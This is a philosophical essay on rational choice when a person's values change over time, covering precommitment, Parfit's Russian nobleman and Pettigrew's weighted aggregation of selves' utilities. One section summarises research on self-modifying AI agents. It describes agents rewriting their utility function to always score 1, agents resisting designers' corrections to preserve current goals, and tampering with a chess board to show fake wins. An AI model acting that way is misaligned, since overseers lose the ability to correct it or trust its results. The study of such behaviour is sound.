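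Given his preferences at the time and what he expects of himself, Ulysses is plainly right to order his crew to tie him to the mast. The encyclopedia nevertheless reports the view that he is not a model agent, because over the whole voyage he does worse than he could have done by sailing freely and keeping to his course. Whether this is a criticism depends on whether rationality requires anything of him over time beyond choosing rationally at each moment. Hedden would say that it doesn't, and that Ulysses is not irrational when he gives the order.

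Strotz was puzzled that people don't precommit more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about what we will want and what opportunities will turn up, which also makes people willing to give something up to keep their options open. This uncertainty seriously limits precommitment when values change. Ulysses knows exactly what the sirens will do to him, and the change will last only as long as the song. A person deciding at twenty how to restrict herself at fifty knows much less about what she will be restricting or why she might object by then.

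### Keeping to a plan one no longer prefers

Resolute choice would give an agent the benefits of binding herself in advance without her having to do so. Edward McClennen defended it in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where, in a passage Lotito quotes, the resolute agent treats her evaluation at the start "as dispositive of evaluation in the future". She foresees the change of preference, as the sophisticated chooser does, but she doesn't treat it as a fixed fact to which she can only adapt. McClennen defends resolute choice on largely pragmatic grounds. The resolute drug user does better than the sophisticated one by the ranking she has at the start, and she doesn't have to pay a clinic.

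The main objection arises at the second choice, when she has tried the drug and prefers to continue. Stopping would be better by the ranking she had last month, but she no longer has that ranking, and nothing she does now can change the plan's earlier appeal. Strotz had already said that it isn't rational to obey such a plan merely because it was the best when viewed from an earlier date.

McClennen's defender can reply that a person who has made a resolution may come to value keeping it, and people do feel this way about their plans. But if she values keeping it enough, she no longer prefers to go on, all things considered, and even a naive chooser with her preferences would stop. The defender has removed the conflict by assuming that her later preferences fit her plan better than Hammond supposed. If she does still prefer to go on, all things considered, then stopping would mean choosing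 against everything she values at the time, and it remains hard to see what reason she has to do that.

Resolve is easier to defend when both selves gain from it. Hammond's example doesn't specify how the later self ranks abstaining, since by then it is too late to abstain. Suppose she would rather have tried the drug and stopped than never have tried it. Then both selves are better off if she is the sort of person who keeps resolutions than if she is sophisticated and abstains. This gives her a reason, in advance, to want to be that sort of person. It's less clear that it gives her a reason to stop when the time comes, because she will already have whatever she gained by trusting herself earlier.

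Keeping a resolution is easier to justify when the agent faces temptation than when her values have changed. A learner driver who keeps her resolution to practise is acting on her present values. So is Hammond's drug user when she stops, if she values stopping more but feels a craving to continue. But if addiction has changed what she values, keeping the plan means acting on her past values, which someone who believes in acting on present values alone can't consistently do. She can be sophisticated and she can precommit, but by the time of the second choice she no longer holds the values that made the plan attractive.

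### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known case of precommitment, from *Reasons and Persons*, involves a lasting change of values. A young Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who remains as someone else. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

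Pettigrew cites the nobleman as a model for Fernando, whose binding pension gift works in the same way. By the rule of present values, the young man is right to sign and right to extract the promise. The older man is equally right to try to get the land back, because he is then acting on his own present values. These verdicts don't contradict each other, since two people can have good reasons to work against each other. But the rule gives the couple no guidance on which of the two men should prevail, so the outcome depends on who acted first and how good his lawyer was.

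His wife has to decide whether she owes her promise to the young man or to the husband he became. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, and her husband now wants to release her. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that she had promised the young man, who no longer exists to release her, and that the older man has no right to do it for him. If so, she should keep the promise. That treats the husband fairly literally as two people, and a marriage in which one could disown any promise, or any spouse, on those grounds would be strange.

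In a version of the nobleman's case with the politics reversed, a young landowner who despises charity fears that he will become soft-hearted, and makes his wife promise to block any gift to his tenants. In old age he asks her to let him feed them during a famine. Hardly anyone would want her to refuse, though the case has the same structure and his youthful values were just as sincere. Some of our sympathy for the nobleman must therefore come from what he values, and not from any right of a present self to bind a later one. Burri's suggestion that morally better values should get more weight fits both versions, while the rule of present values, taken alone, fits neither.

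The nobleman could also be wrong about why he will change his mind. Perhaps in middle age he will still care about the peasants but will have learned that a corrupt governor takes any land they are given. In that case only his beliefs will have changed, and the young man would have wanted the document revoked if he had known this. A document can allow for such a case only if its author thought of it, but his wife could have responded to it if he had trusted her to judge his reasons instead of making her promise to ignore them.

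Strotz was willing to let people bind themselves about the more distant future. In the mid-1950s, he wrote that Mr Smith was probably as good a judge as anybody of the relative claims of the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970. Strotz would therefore have let Mr Smith commit his savings, as long as the commitment didn't start for a couple of years. This is sensible when the danger is impatience, because today's Mr Smith gains nothing immediate by favouring one later self over the other. The reasoning doesn't apply to the nobleman, because he favours his present ideals over the ones he expects to replace them, and delaying the gift wouldn't make him any more impartial.

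### Agents that can rewrite their own values

The nobleman needed his wife because he could restrict what his later self would be able to do but couldn't stop his values from changing. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what an artificial agent would do if it could stop its own values from changing. It starts from Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. The paper finds that the argument works for one kind of agent and fails for two others.

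At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and selects the utility function it will have at the next step, which may be the one it already has. The world then returns an observation. The utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

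The agents differ in how they value the future. For a hedonistic agent, the value of an action at step t is

E[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]

where E stands for the agent's expectation, hₖ is the history up to step k, and the sum runs over every step from t on. The function uₖ₊₁ is whichever utility function the agent will have just selected at step k, so new values judge what happens once they are in place. An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both judge the whole future by the utility function they have now:

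E[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) ]

The ignorant and realistic agents calculate the expectation differently. The ignorant agent predicts its future actions as if it would keep following its current policy (its rule for picking actions), however it modifies itself. The realistic agent takes into account that a new utility function would change how it acts.

| Agent | Values that judge the future | Future actions it expects | Attitude to rewriting itself |
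|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have at each step | Current or new policy, with the same result | Favours it |
| Ignorant | Those it has now | Those of its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Those it has now | Those of the policy it will actually have | Avoids any change that would make it act worse by its current values |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command because every later position then scores 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), which good chess cannot exceed. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command, since it expects to play the same moves either way and judges them by the same standard. It may therefore rewrite or damage itself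 by accident. A realistic agent predicts that its successor would have no reason to win and would play badly. It doesn't type the command, because its current utility function still counts wins.

The proof for realistic agents is short. Suppose such an agent is considering a change that would make it act worse, by its current utility function, after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some positive probability, the change lowers its expected current utility, and keeping its present policy would be better. An agent that chooses optimally therefore won't make the change, and the same argument applies at each later step. It may still alter itself in harmless ways, for instance to compute faster. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, but this is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues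 later showed that for realistic agents every optimal policy avoids harmful changes, at least in the situations the agent will actually reach.

The ignorant agent mispredicts what it will later do, like the naive chooser described earlier, while the realistic agent is a sophisticated chooser that acts on its present values. The hedonistic agent follows the last section's proposal to judge each moment by what the person endorses at that moment. The chess program is an extreme case of the problem Pettigrew finds with that proposal, because it learns to want whatever happens.

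The theorem has limited scope, even as a result about ideally rational agents. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its modifications affect its observations only through the actions that follow. This excludes a common reason why people try to change. Aneri's superiors might be able to tell which recruits sincerely believe in the rules, and promote only those. If she wanted the rank to reform the force, her present values could favour becoming more of a conformist. The realistic agent never faces such a choice, because nobody in its world can see its values and reward it for them. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function. A realistic chess program whose utility is the reward it receives might still tamper with the board so that it showed wins that never took place.

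### Present values as a tyrant

Everitt and colleagues don't regard the realistic agent as ideal. Its safety against self-modification is of little use if the values it protects are bad. If its designers specified its first utility function badly and tried to correct it, the agent would resist, because the correction would make things worse by its current values. If the designers had meant its values to develop as it learned, it would want to modify itself to stop learning.

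Acting on present values alone can require people to refuse experiences that would change those values, even if they would later be content with the change. Suppose a man of twenty cares about status above everything else. He doesn't care what he will value later, and he has no wish to be different. He is offered a year's work abroad, and knows from his friends' experience that it would probably leave him caring more about other people and less about rank, and that he would be content with the change. By his present values, the year would lead to a life spent on the wrong things, so he ought to refuse it. The more strongly he holds his values, the more reason the rule gives him to refuse any experience that might weaken them. Pettigrew objects that it should be rationally permissible to "escape your current values", since otherwise we fall into a kind of parochialism or conservatism.

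A defender of present values can rightly point out that most people aren't like the man who cares only about status. Many of us, like Giang, already want our values to change. But that doesn't help this man, who most needs a way out. A believer in Parfit's critical version could say that reason requires him to be open to other values, which would give him a reason to go abroad. But that reason would depend on a claim about which values are rational to hold, and we would need an argument for that claim that didn't rely on his present values.

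A person who acts only on his present values can still constrain his later selves if he can precommit. Otherwise, when his values change through age, illness or falling in love, he is free to act on the new ones. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over, but Strotz added that the one in charge might set up an irrevocable trust. The better a person's means of precommitment, the longer his present values can keep determining what he does after he would have outgrown them. An agent that can edit its own utility function need never outgrow its present values.

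The defender's last resort is to deny that anything is wrong with this. When the man considers going abroad, his present values are the only ones he has, and to him the later contentment looks like that of someone who has been talked out of everything important. We can't show him he is mistaken by appealing to values he doesn't share. This is a fair reply if we are trying to persuade him. It is weaker as a theory of what he ought to do, because his later self could say the same about him, and his only advantage over that later self is that he is the one choosing now. For it to be rational for him to go, his later values would need some weight that his present values don't give them. They couldn't have all the weight, or, like the chess program, he would have a reason to adopt any values that were easy to satisfy.

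## Combining the selves by a weighted average of their utilities

Pettigrew proposes giving every self's values some weight. He treats a person who faces such a choice as a corporate entity whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her decision then resembles other problems of combining a group's judgments, such as working out what climate scientists collectively think about sea levels. The man who cares only about status might have reason to go abroad after all, because the values of the self who would come back from that year would also count.

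### The aggregate utility rule

A state has to include more than it did for the learner driver. It specifies both what the world outside the agent is like and what utility function she has at each time in her life. Two states might contain the same police career and differ only in whether Aneri comes to value conformity more. She values an act in four steps.

1. She lists the states that might obtain if she performed the act, and gives each one a credence.
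2. For each state, she works out how strongly each of her selves in that state values the world it contains.
3. She takes a weighted average of those utilities, using weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
4. She multiplies each state's average by her credence in that state, and adds up the results.

She should choose an act with the highest total. In symbols,

V(a) = Σₛ P(s‖a) × [ Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ × Uₛ,ᵢ(a & wₛ) ]

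Here wₛ is the world in state s, Uₛ,ᵢ is the utility function of her self at time i in that state, and αₛ,ᵢ is that self's weight. The formula is called the aggregate utility rule. The Uₛ,ᵢ are her local utilities, and the average in square brackets is her decision-making utility. The weights can differ between states but must add up to 1 in each. Pettigrew argues separately that one scale can measure all the selves' utilities and that an average is the right way to combine them.

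P has no time attached because the rule uses only the present self's credences. Franklin's case showed that these credences can already take account of what a later self will believe. Present utilities can't take account of later values in the same way unless objectivism is true, so Aneri's later utilities have to enter the formula separately.

Averaging credences can also lose information. Philippe Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose a tenth are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Both drew white. Each thinks the number is even only if the other also drew white, so each answers 0.1, and the average is 0.1. But an observer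 who knows the set-up can tell from these answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls such cases "complementary ignorance", a term it takes from Mongin and Marcus Pivato. A person usually remembers what her earlier selves learned, and if she finds out what a later self will think, she can reason from it as the observer does.

### Aneri's decision

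Pettigrew gives Aneri the following utilities, which replace the yearly ratings used earlier.

| Self | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri in the past | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri later, if she takes the conservation job | 3 | 5 |

If she joins the police, the selves in that life are the first three, and they rate it at 3, 3 and 10. If she takes the conservation job, every self in that life rates it at 5. The remaining two figures aren't used. Aneri the police officer would rate conservation work at only 1, but that self won't exist if Aneri goes into conservation. This fits a principle Bykvist had defended, that whether you should lead a life doesn't depend on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it.

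Suppose that her past selves get no weight, her present self gets α, and her later self gets the rest. Conservation work is worth 5 whatever α is, and police work is worth

3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 0.71, and take the conservation job if it is more.

| Present self's weight | Value of police work | Value of conservation work |
|---|---|---|
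| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 5/7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

The top row is the rule of present values, so that rule is a special case of Pettigrew's. In the bottom row, only the later self counts. Giving her past selves some weight would count against police work, because they agree with her present self. But if her past, present and later selves had equal weight, police work would still have the highest average, at 16/3, or about 5.3.

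The utility of 10 exaggerates the case for joining the police, because in the original story police work would fit Aneri's later values only very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones. If the later self's rating were 5.5 instead of 10, Aneri should join only if her present self's weight were below 0.2, which would give her later self more than four times the weight of the self who is choosing.

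She may also doubt that the job would change her. Let q be her credence that it would raise her later rating of police work from 3 to 10, and suppose her present and later selves get equal weight. Becoming an officer is then worth 6.5 if her values change and 3 if they don't, so its expected value is 3 + 3.5q, which is more than 5 only if q is greater than 4/7. The average values of the English trainees hardly changed in nine months, which gives her some reason to set q below 4/7.

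So the answer depends heavily on α, which the rule doesn't specify. Burri objects in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* that Fernando therefore can't use the rule to decide whether to sign up for the donations, because he can make either choice and then find weights that fit it. She allows that he can use the rule to check a decision he has already made, but he wanted help making it. Pettigrew accepts that rationality puts few limits on the weights, and he spends the second half of his book on which weights are reasonable.

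The check does exclude some choices, because an average can't be higher than the highest figure in it or lower than the lowest. If Aneri's later self rated police work at 4.5, the average for police work would lie between 3 and 4.5 whatever the weights, and conservation work, at 5, would be the only rational choice. But in the cases that people find hard, at least one self usually rates each option highly, so the weights largely determine which choice is rational.

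### Agreement for opposite reasons

One could also let each self calculate the expected utility of each option, using its own credences and utilities, and then average the results. Economists call this ex ante aggregation. Ex post aggregation combines the utilities and settles on one set of credences before calculating expected utilities. Pettigrew's rule is ex post and uses the present self's credences. The two methods give the same result when every self has the same credences and the weights are fixed, but they can conflict when credences differ.

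Pettigrew illustrates the conflict with two people, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to go to the cinema. The only film showing, *Washington*, could be either a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would enjoy the biopic and hate the drama, while Noni would hate the biopic and enjoy the drama. Each is 75% confident that it is the film she would enjoy. Staying at home has a utility of 0 for both.

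| | Utility of biopic | Utility of drama | Credence in biopic | Expected utility of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maura | 3 | −5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Noni | −5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average of the two columns of utilities | −1 | −1 | any | −1 |

By the ex ante method, the outing is worth 1, the average of their two expected utilities, so they should go. By the ex post method, it is worth −1 whichever film is showing, so they should stay home.

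The ex post method ranks staying at home above going out, even though Maura and Noni both prefer going out. This violates Weak Pareto, the very plausible condition that if everyone in a group strictly prefers one option to another, the group should rank that option higher too. The ex ante method always satisfies Weak Pareto, because if every member gives an option a higher expected utility, any weighted average of those utilities is also higher for that option.

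Pettigrew rejects Weak Pareto because Maura and Noni agree only on the surface. In *Spurious Unanimity* (1997), Mongin imagined a poor country whose inhabitants all want a bridge to their rich and fast-growing neighbour. Some consider their traditional way of life backward and expect foreign goods and techniques to replace it. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin called this unanimity spurious and argued that it gives an international organisation no reason to build the bridge, because one group hopes for the change that the other would hate.

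Spurious agreement is easy to produce. Suppose that one person prefers tea to coffee and thinks it will probably rain tomorrow, while another prefers coffee and thinks it will probably stay dry. Both will prefer a voucher that gives tea if it rains and coffee if it doesn't over one that does the reverse, since each expects to get the drink she likes. Mongin showed that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, any two people with different credences who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree spuriously about infinitely many options. Such agreement can arise even between people with the same beliefs. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), people who share a range of credences and can't settle on one of them can reach the same judgment despite opposed tastes, by relying on different credences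 within the range.

Even someone who averages expected utilities sometimes has to override a judgment that everyone shares. Pettigrew uses a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped together in one of two flooding shafts. Rescuers can block one shaft, which saves all ten if the miners are in it and none if they aren't, or they can block neither and lose one miner. Kai is certain that the miners are in shaft A and Leo is certain that they are in shaft B, so both think that blocking neither shaft is a mistake, though each ranks it second. But blocking neither is plainly the sensible compromise, and if we count each life as one unit of utility and average Kai's and Leo's expected utilities equally, it scores 9 while blocking either shaft scores 5.

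Still, the miners' case doesn't refute Weak Pareto, which concerns agreement that one particular option is better than another. Kai and Leo don't agree on which shaft to block. Maura and Noni do agree on an option, and a defender of Weak Pareto can ask who would be entitled to complain if they went, since each is willing to take the risk, knowing that the other expects a different film. This is a strong reply for two adults, who may take risks with their own time. It is weaker for the selves of one person, because the later self has to live with the choice but can't consent to the risk before the present self takes it.

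Mongin's conclusion was also more limited than the one Pettigrew needs. He argued that an observer need not follow a spurious unanimity, but added that the observer need not make the opposite choice either. To conclude that Maura and Noni should stay at home, we must also accept that the group's utilities are an average of theirs. The reason to stay at home is that one of them is certain to be miserable on the outing and will lose more than the other gains. The outing appeals to both only because each is confident that the other is wrong.

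### What Weak Pareto would cost

Another argument against the ex ante method doesn't depend on intuitions about bridges or films. Suppose we want a group's ranking of options to satisfy Weak Pareto and also to be the ranking of an ideally rational individual, one who maximises expected utility with a single credence function and a single utility function. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved that if the members' credences and utilities are sufficiently varied, the only way to satisfy both requirements is to make one member a dictator, whose credences and utilities become the group's.

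The two-person version is easier to state, and Mongin proves it in a slightly different framework in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. Suppose two people, like Maura and Noni, have different credences, and neither one's utility function is just the other's rescaled or turned upside down. If the group's ranking satisfies Weak Pareto and comes from expected utilities, it must be the same as one of their rankings. A slightly stronger Pareto condition also requires the group to prefer an option when one member strictly prefers it and the other is indifferent. No ranking based on expected utilities can meet that condition. Even a dictatorship fails, because the group is indifferent whenever the dictator is, even if the other member has a strict preference.

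A weighted average of Maura's and Noni's expected utilities satisfies the stronger condition. By the theorem, no single set of credences and utilities could produce the resulting ranking, so the ranking must break one of Savage's conditions for rational preference. A committee might tolerate that, but it is harder for a person to, because she has to act on the ranking as her own, and expected utility theorists apply those conditions to any ranking a person acts on.

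Pettigrew uses the theorem as a reason to give up Weak Pareto. But he describes it as showing that no ranking satisfies both requirements, which leaves out the dictator, a serious option for changing selves. If the present self is the dictator, the result is the rule of present values, which satisfies Weak Pareto because whenever all the selves agree, the present self agrees too. So a defender of present values can use the theorem to argue that if we want to respect every agreement among our selves and still be coherent, one self has to decide alone, and the obvious candidate is the one making the choice. To answer her, Pettigrew needs spurious unanimity, which gives him a reason to think that some of those agreements don't deserve respect.

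Mongin considered a compromise in which agreement about an option is binding only when the members also share the credences and utilities behind it. This removes the impossibility, because some rules without a dictator then satisfy both requirements. But he found the compromise unconvincing because of cases like the urn, where two people hold the same mistaken belief because neither has seen the other's evidence.

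### How much detail to include

Ex post aggregation has its own problem, because its recommendation can depend on how much detail the description of a decision includes. Suppose that Maura and Noni leave out the type of film and ask only whether to see *Washington*. Seeing it has a utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 for Maura and also 1 for Noni. The average is 1, so the ex post method recommends going. When they include the type of film, the method gives the outing a utility of −1 and recommends staying at home. Neither woman has changed her mind or contradicted herself, since the utility each gives to seeing *Washington* is her own average of her utilities for the two possible films.

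Matthias Hild's *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* (2001) calls a method stable if a group makes the same choice whether it describes its options coarsely or in more detail. It shows that ex ante methods are generally stable, that ex post methods are unstable except in special cases, and that one further condition leads to an endless series of reversals. *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, 2003) likewise shows that a group's preference may keep switching back and forth as its members add information to the description.

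The instability has the same source as the conflict over Weak Pareto. In the coarse description, each woman's utility for seeing *Washington* already reflects her guess about what kind of film it is, so averaging those utilities means averaging two expected utilities, which is what the ex ante method does.

Pettigrew thinks the problem will be widespread for changing selves. He proves that the coarse and detailed descriptions must agree if a person is certain how her values will develop and expects no new evidence, and he observes that people are seldom in that position. But the two descriptions can agree without those conditions. Suppose a historian is deciding whether to spend her career finding out if a famous letter is genuine. She now thinks it is equally likely to be genuine or forged, and she rates the career at 1 either way. She expects that in five years she will have evidence that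 makes her 75% confident of one answer, and that she will have staked her reputation on that answer. She will then rate the career at 3 if the answer is right and at −5 if it is wrong. All her selves would rate a different career at 0.

Under the coarse description, studying the letter is worth 1 to her now and 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 to her later self, so it is worth 1 overall. The detailed description separates the case where her later answer is right, which she now thinks has probability 0.75, from the case where it is wrong. With equal weights, the career is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 in the first case and (1 − 5)/2 = −2 in the second, so the expected value is again 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1. The descriptions agree even though she will learn something and doesn't know how her values will change. They agree whenever each later self has today's credences updated on new evidence and knows its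 own values, and the weights are the same in every state.

The cinema problem returns when a person expects her beliefs to change for some other reason. Suppose that Aneri's later self will rate police work at 12 if the laws she enforces are just and at 2 if they are not, while her present self rates it at 3 in both cases. Her present credence that the laws are just is 0.4, but she expects the training to leave her 80% confident that they are just, whether or not they are. Her later self's overall rating of police work is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, as in Pettigrew's figures, and with equal weights police work beats conservation work by 6.5 to 5. If she instead treats just and unjust laws as separate cases, her present credences apply, and the average of her later self's ratings falls to 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. Police work is then worth 4.5, so she should choose conservation work.

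The detailed description seems to give the right answer, because Aneri's later values deserve some weight in the decision but the unfounded confidence that came with them doesn't. This supports Pettigrew's remedy, which is to keep adding detail to the description until more detail wouldn't change the utilities of any past, present or possible future self. For someone who only ever cares about pleasure and pain, the description would need to specify how much of each she would feel, but not the number of stars in the universe. Lara Buchak had earlier used the same remedy to protect her theory of risk from a similar instability.

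The remedy settles which description counts, and it isn't arbitrary, because it follows from the idea that we should combine reasons before verdicts. But it is hard to use, because Aneri would have to include everything that any possible future self might care about, including things that may not have occurred to her. She also can't assume that a fairly detailed description is nearly right, because where preferences keep flipping, adding a detail can take her from the correct choice to the wrong one. She won't know that she has added enough until she has added everything that matters. Pettigrew describes her choice with only two possible worlds, one for each job. By his own standard, that is acceptable only if further details, such as which laws she would have to enforce, would make no difference.

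### Lives that contain different numbers of selves

A committee usually has the same members whichever way it votes, but a person's choices affect which selves she will have and how many. We can apply the rule to such choices because the weights add up to 1 in each state separately. But it gives strange results if we set the weights in what looks like the fairest way.

The value that equal weights give an option depends on how we count selves. If Aneri has one present self and one later self, equal weights make police work worth 6.5. If she has a new self each year and will spend forty years in the police, her present self's weight falls to 1/41, and police work is worth about 9.8. The job and her values are the same in both cases. Anyone who says all her selves should count equally must therefore first decide how long a self lasts.

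Length of life causes a more serious problem. Suppose that a woman will live for another twenty years, or for thirty if she has an operation. Her selves over the next twenty years would rate the longer life at 8 and the shorter life at 7. Her selves in the extra ten years would be less satisfied, and would rate the longer life at 4, but they would still prefer it to the shorter life, which they would rate at 2. If each year's self has equal weight, the longer life is worth

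(20 × 8 + 10 × 4) / 30 ≈ 6.7

and the shorter life is worth 7. She should refuse the operation, although every self she could ever have would want her to accept it. The extra selves lower the average of the longer life, while their low opinion of the shorter life doesn't count because they wouldn't exist in it.

This result can't be defended as a case of spurious unanimity. Her selves all rank the longer life first, and because the example involves no uncertainty, they can't be relying on different beliefs. Pettigrew could avoid the result by giving the extra selves less weight. Equal weights give them a combined weight of a third, but the operation is the better choice if that weight is below a quarter. His rule permits this, and there may be independent reasons to count distant selves for less. But if she reduces their weight only because equal weights led to the wrong answer, she is relying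 on a judgment about the operation that she didn't get from the rule.

She might instead add up her selves' utilities. The longer life would then score 200 and the shorter life 140, so she would have the operation. But totals depend on where the utility scale puts its zero. If we subtract 10 from each self's utility, which should make no difference, the longer life scores −100 and the shorter life −60, so she would refuse it. The shorter life has the higher average on both scales, so averaging at least ranks the two lives consistently, even when all her selves would reject the ranking.

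## Measuring different selves' utilities on one scale

An average of selves' utilities is meaningful only if the utilities are on the same scale. We assumed a common scale in the figures for Aneri. Her later self, as an officer, rated police work at 10 and conservation work at 1, but we could record the same values by halving both figures or subtracting 6 from both. If her present and later selves have equal weight, either change reverses the advice.

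| Record of the officer's values | Police work | Conservation work | Average for a police career | Average for a conservation career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 1 | (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 | 5 |
| Halved | 5 | 0.5 | (3 + 5)/2 = 4 | 5 |
| Lowered by 6 | 4 | −5 | (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 | 5 |

The last column never changes because the officer doesn't exist in that life. Pettigrew compares the mistake to finding the Earth's mean temperature by averaging Celsius readings from the northern hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the southern.

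Economists have long faced the problem of comparing different people's utilities. R. A. Briggs first raised it for the selves of one person, in *Transformative Experience and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2015). Pettigrew thinks it can be solved because he is a realist about utilities, which he takes to measure how strongly a self desires an outcome. Stronger desires bring stronger hopes and worse disappointments, and people take bigger risks to satisfy them. The economist John Harsanyi, drawing on his own experience, wrote that if someone risked his life escaping from a despotic government to get a university education, we can be fairly sure that he valued the education very highly.

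### Measuring one self by gambles

The link between desire and risk is the basis of the standard way to measure utilities, which comes from Frank Ramsey and from von Neumann and Morgenstern. We give the person's worst outcome any number a, and her best outcome any higher number b. For each outcome in between, we look for the gamble between the best and the worst that she considers exactly as good as having that outcome for sure. If the gamble gives her the best outcome with probability p, then

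U(outcome) = (1 − p) × a + p × b

For the learner driver, the best outcome is to pass without practising and the worst is to practise and fail. Suppose she would trade a certain pass after practice for an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, but would not accept worse odds. If a is 0 and b is 10, her utility for practising and passing is 8. If a is 1 and b is 21, it is 17. These two figures appear in columns U and U′ of the earlier table, and they differ only because we chose different end points.

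Some economists define utility by the gambles a person is willing to take. Pettigrew instead treats those choices as a way to measure utility, much as a thermometer measures temperature. The measurement is usually accurate but can fail, for example when a person wants something badly but is too timid to gamble for it.

The procedure measures only one self at a time. We choose the end points a and b for the present Aneri, then choose them again for the officer, and neither self's gambles give us a reason to prefer one pair of end points to another.

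### Imagining being the other self

Harsanyi put different people's utilities on one scale by extending the gambles to include which person one would be. Suppose Aneri knows two friends, Ben and Camille, very well. She can then compare being Ben in one situation with being Camille in another, and can consider gambles that might make her either of them. Her preferences among these options are called empathetic preferences. If we find the combinations of friend and situation she ranks best and worst, and measure the others by gambles between those two, Ben's and Camille's utilities will be on one scale. To qualify as empathy, her ranking of situations for Ben must match Ben's own, and likewise for Camille.

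Aneri could try the same with her selves, by comparing life as her present self working in conservation with life as a police officer. Most people probably know their own future minds better than their friends' minds. But Pettigrew points out that empathy is most likely to fail in the hard cases. Someone without children would have to judge whether losing his job now is worse than being a parent whose child loses her job, and Paul argues that he can't.

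Even accurate empathy may not be enough. Harsanyi's condition requires Aneri to rank the officer's situations as the officer would, but it doesn't settle how the officer's whole range of utilities compares with her own. The present Aneri might think it rather sad to be a contented conformist, while the officer might think it sad to have been so restless. Each could reproduce the other's ranking perfectly and still disagree about which of them was better satisfied, so we would again have to choose between two selves. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the extended preferences that grew out of Harsanyi's idea make better sense than critics have supposed, but don't offer a promising way to rescue the theory that well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

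### Matching the best and the worst

To put two selves' utilities on one scale, we need only two outcomes for one self that are exactly as good, respectively, as two outcomes for the other, provided each self's two outcomes differ in value. Similarly, anyone who knows that water freezes at 0°C and 32°F, and boils at 100°C and 212°F, can convert every other temperature.

The zero-one rule matches people's utility scales at their endpoints. It assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to her best, on the grounds that nothing can be worse for her than her worst outcome or better than her best.

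Pettigrew's counterexample is Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrible things that could happen to the people he loves. Suppose that on some fixed scale his worst outcome is at −10, his best at 10, and a lemon ice cream at 6. Under the zero-one rule, the ice cream is worth 16/20, or 0.8. If he then imagines something at −30, its worth rises to 36/40, or 0.9, although only his worst outcome has changed. Kimmy has the opposite habit. If she starts from the same figures and imagines a paradise at 30, her ice cream falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

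Some people do seem to rate their lives this way. After a calamity, they report lower well-being for a while and then return to about their old rating, perhaps because they have now seen how bad things can get. Pettigrew replies that a report of well-being differs from a measure of how much someone values an outcome. It is hard to believe that Michael wants the ice cream more than he did a minute ago.

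### What stays the same when values change

In *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006), Jacob Ross considered moral uncertainty, where a person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct wants to average the verdicts of several. Theories based on rights may disagree about whether torturing ten people is worse than killing one. But Ross suggested that they must agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated, so two such outcomes of unequal value can fix a common scale.

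Using two fixed points is little help in comparing strangers' utilities. Aneri and Blandine may both think it unimportant whether the tree outside their door is an ash or an oak, but these outcomes needn't have the same utility for both of them. The method looks more promising for comparing one person's earlier and later selves, since a later self can remember what she used to care about. Police training won't alter how much Aneri likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream, so those might serve as the two fixed points.

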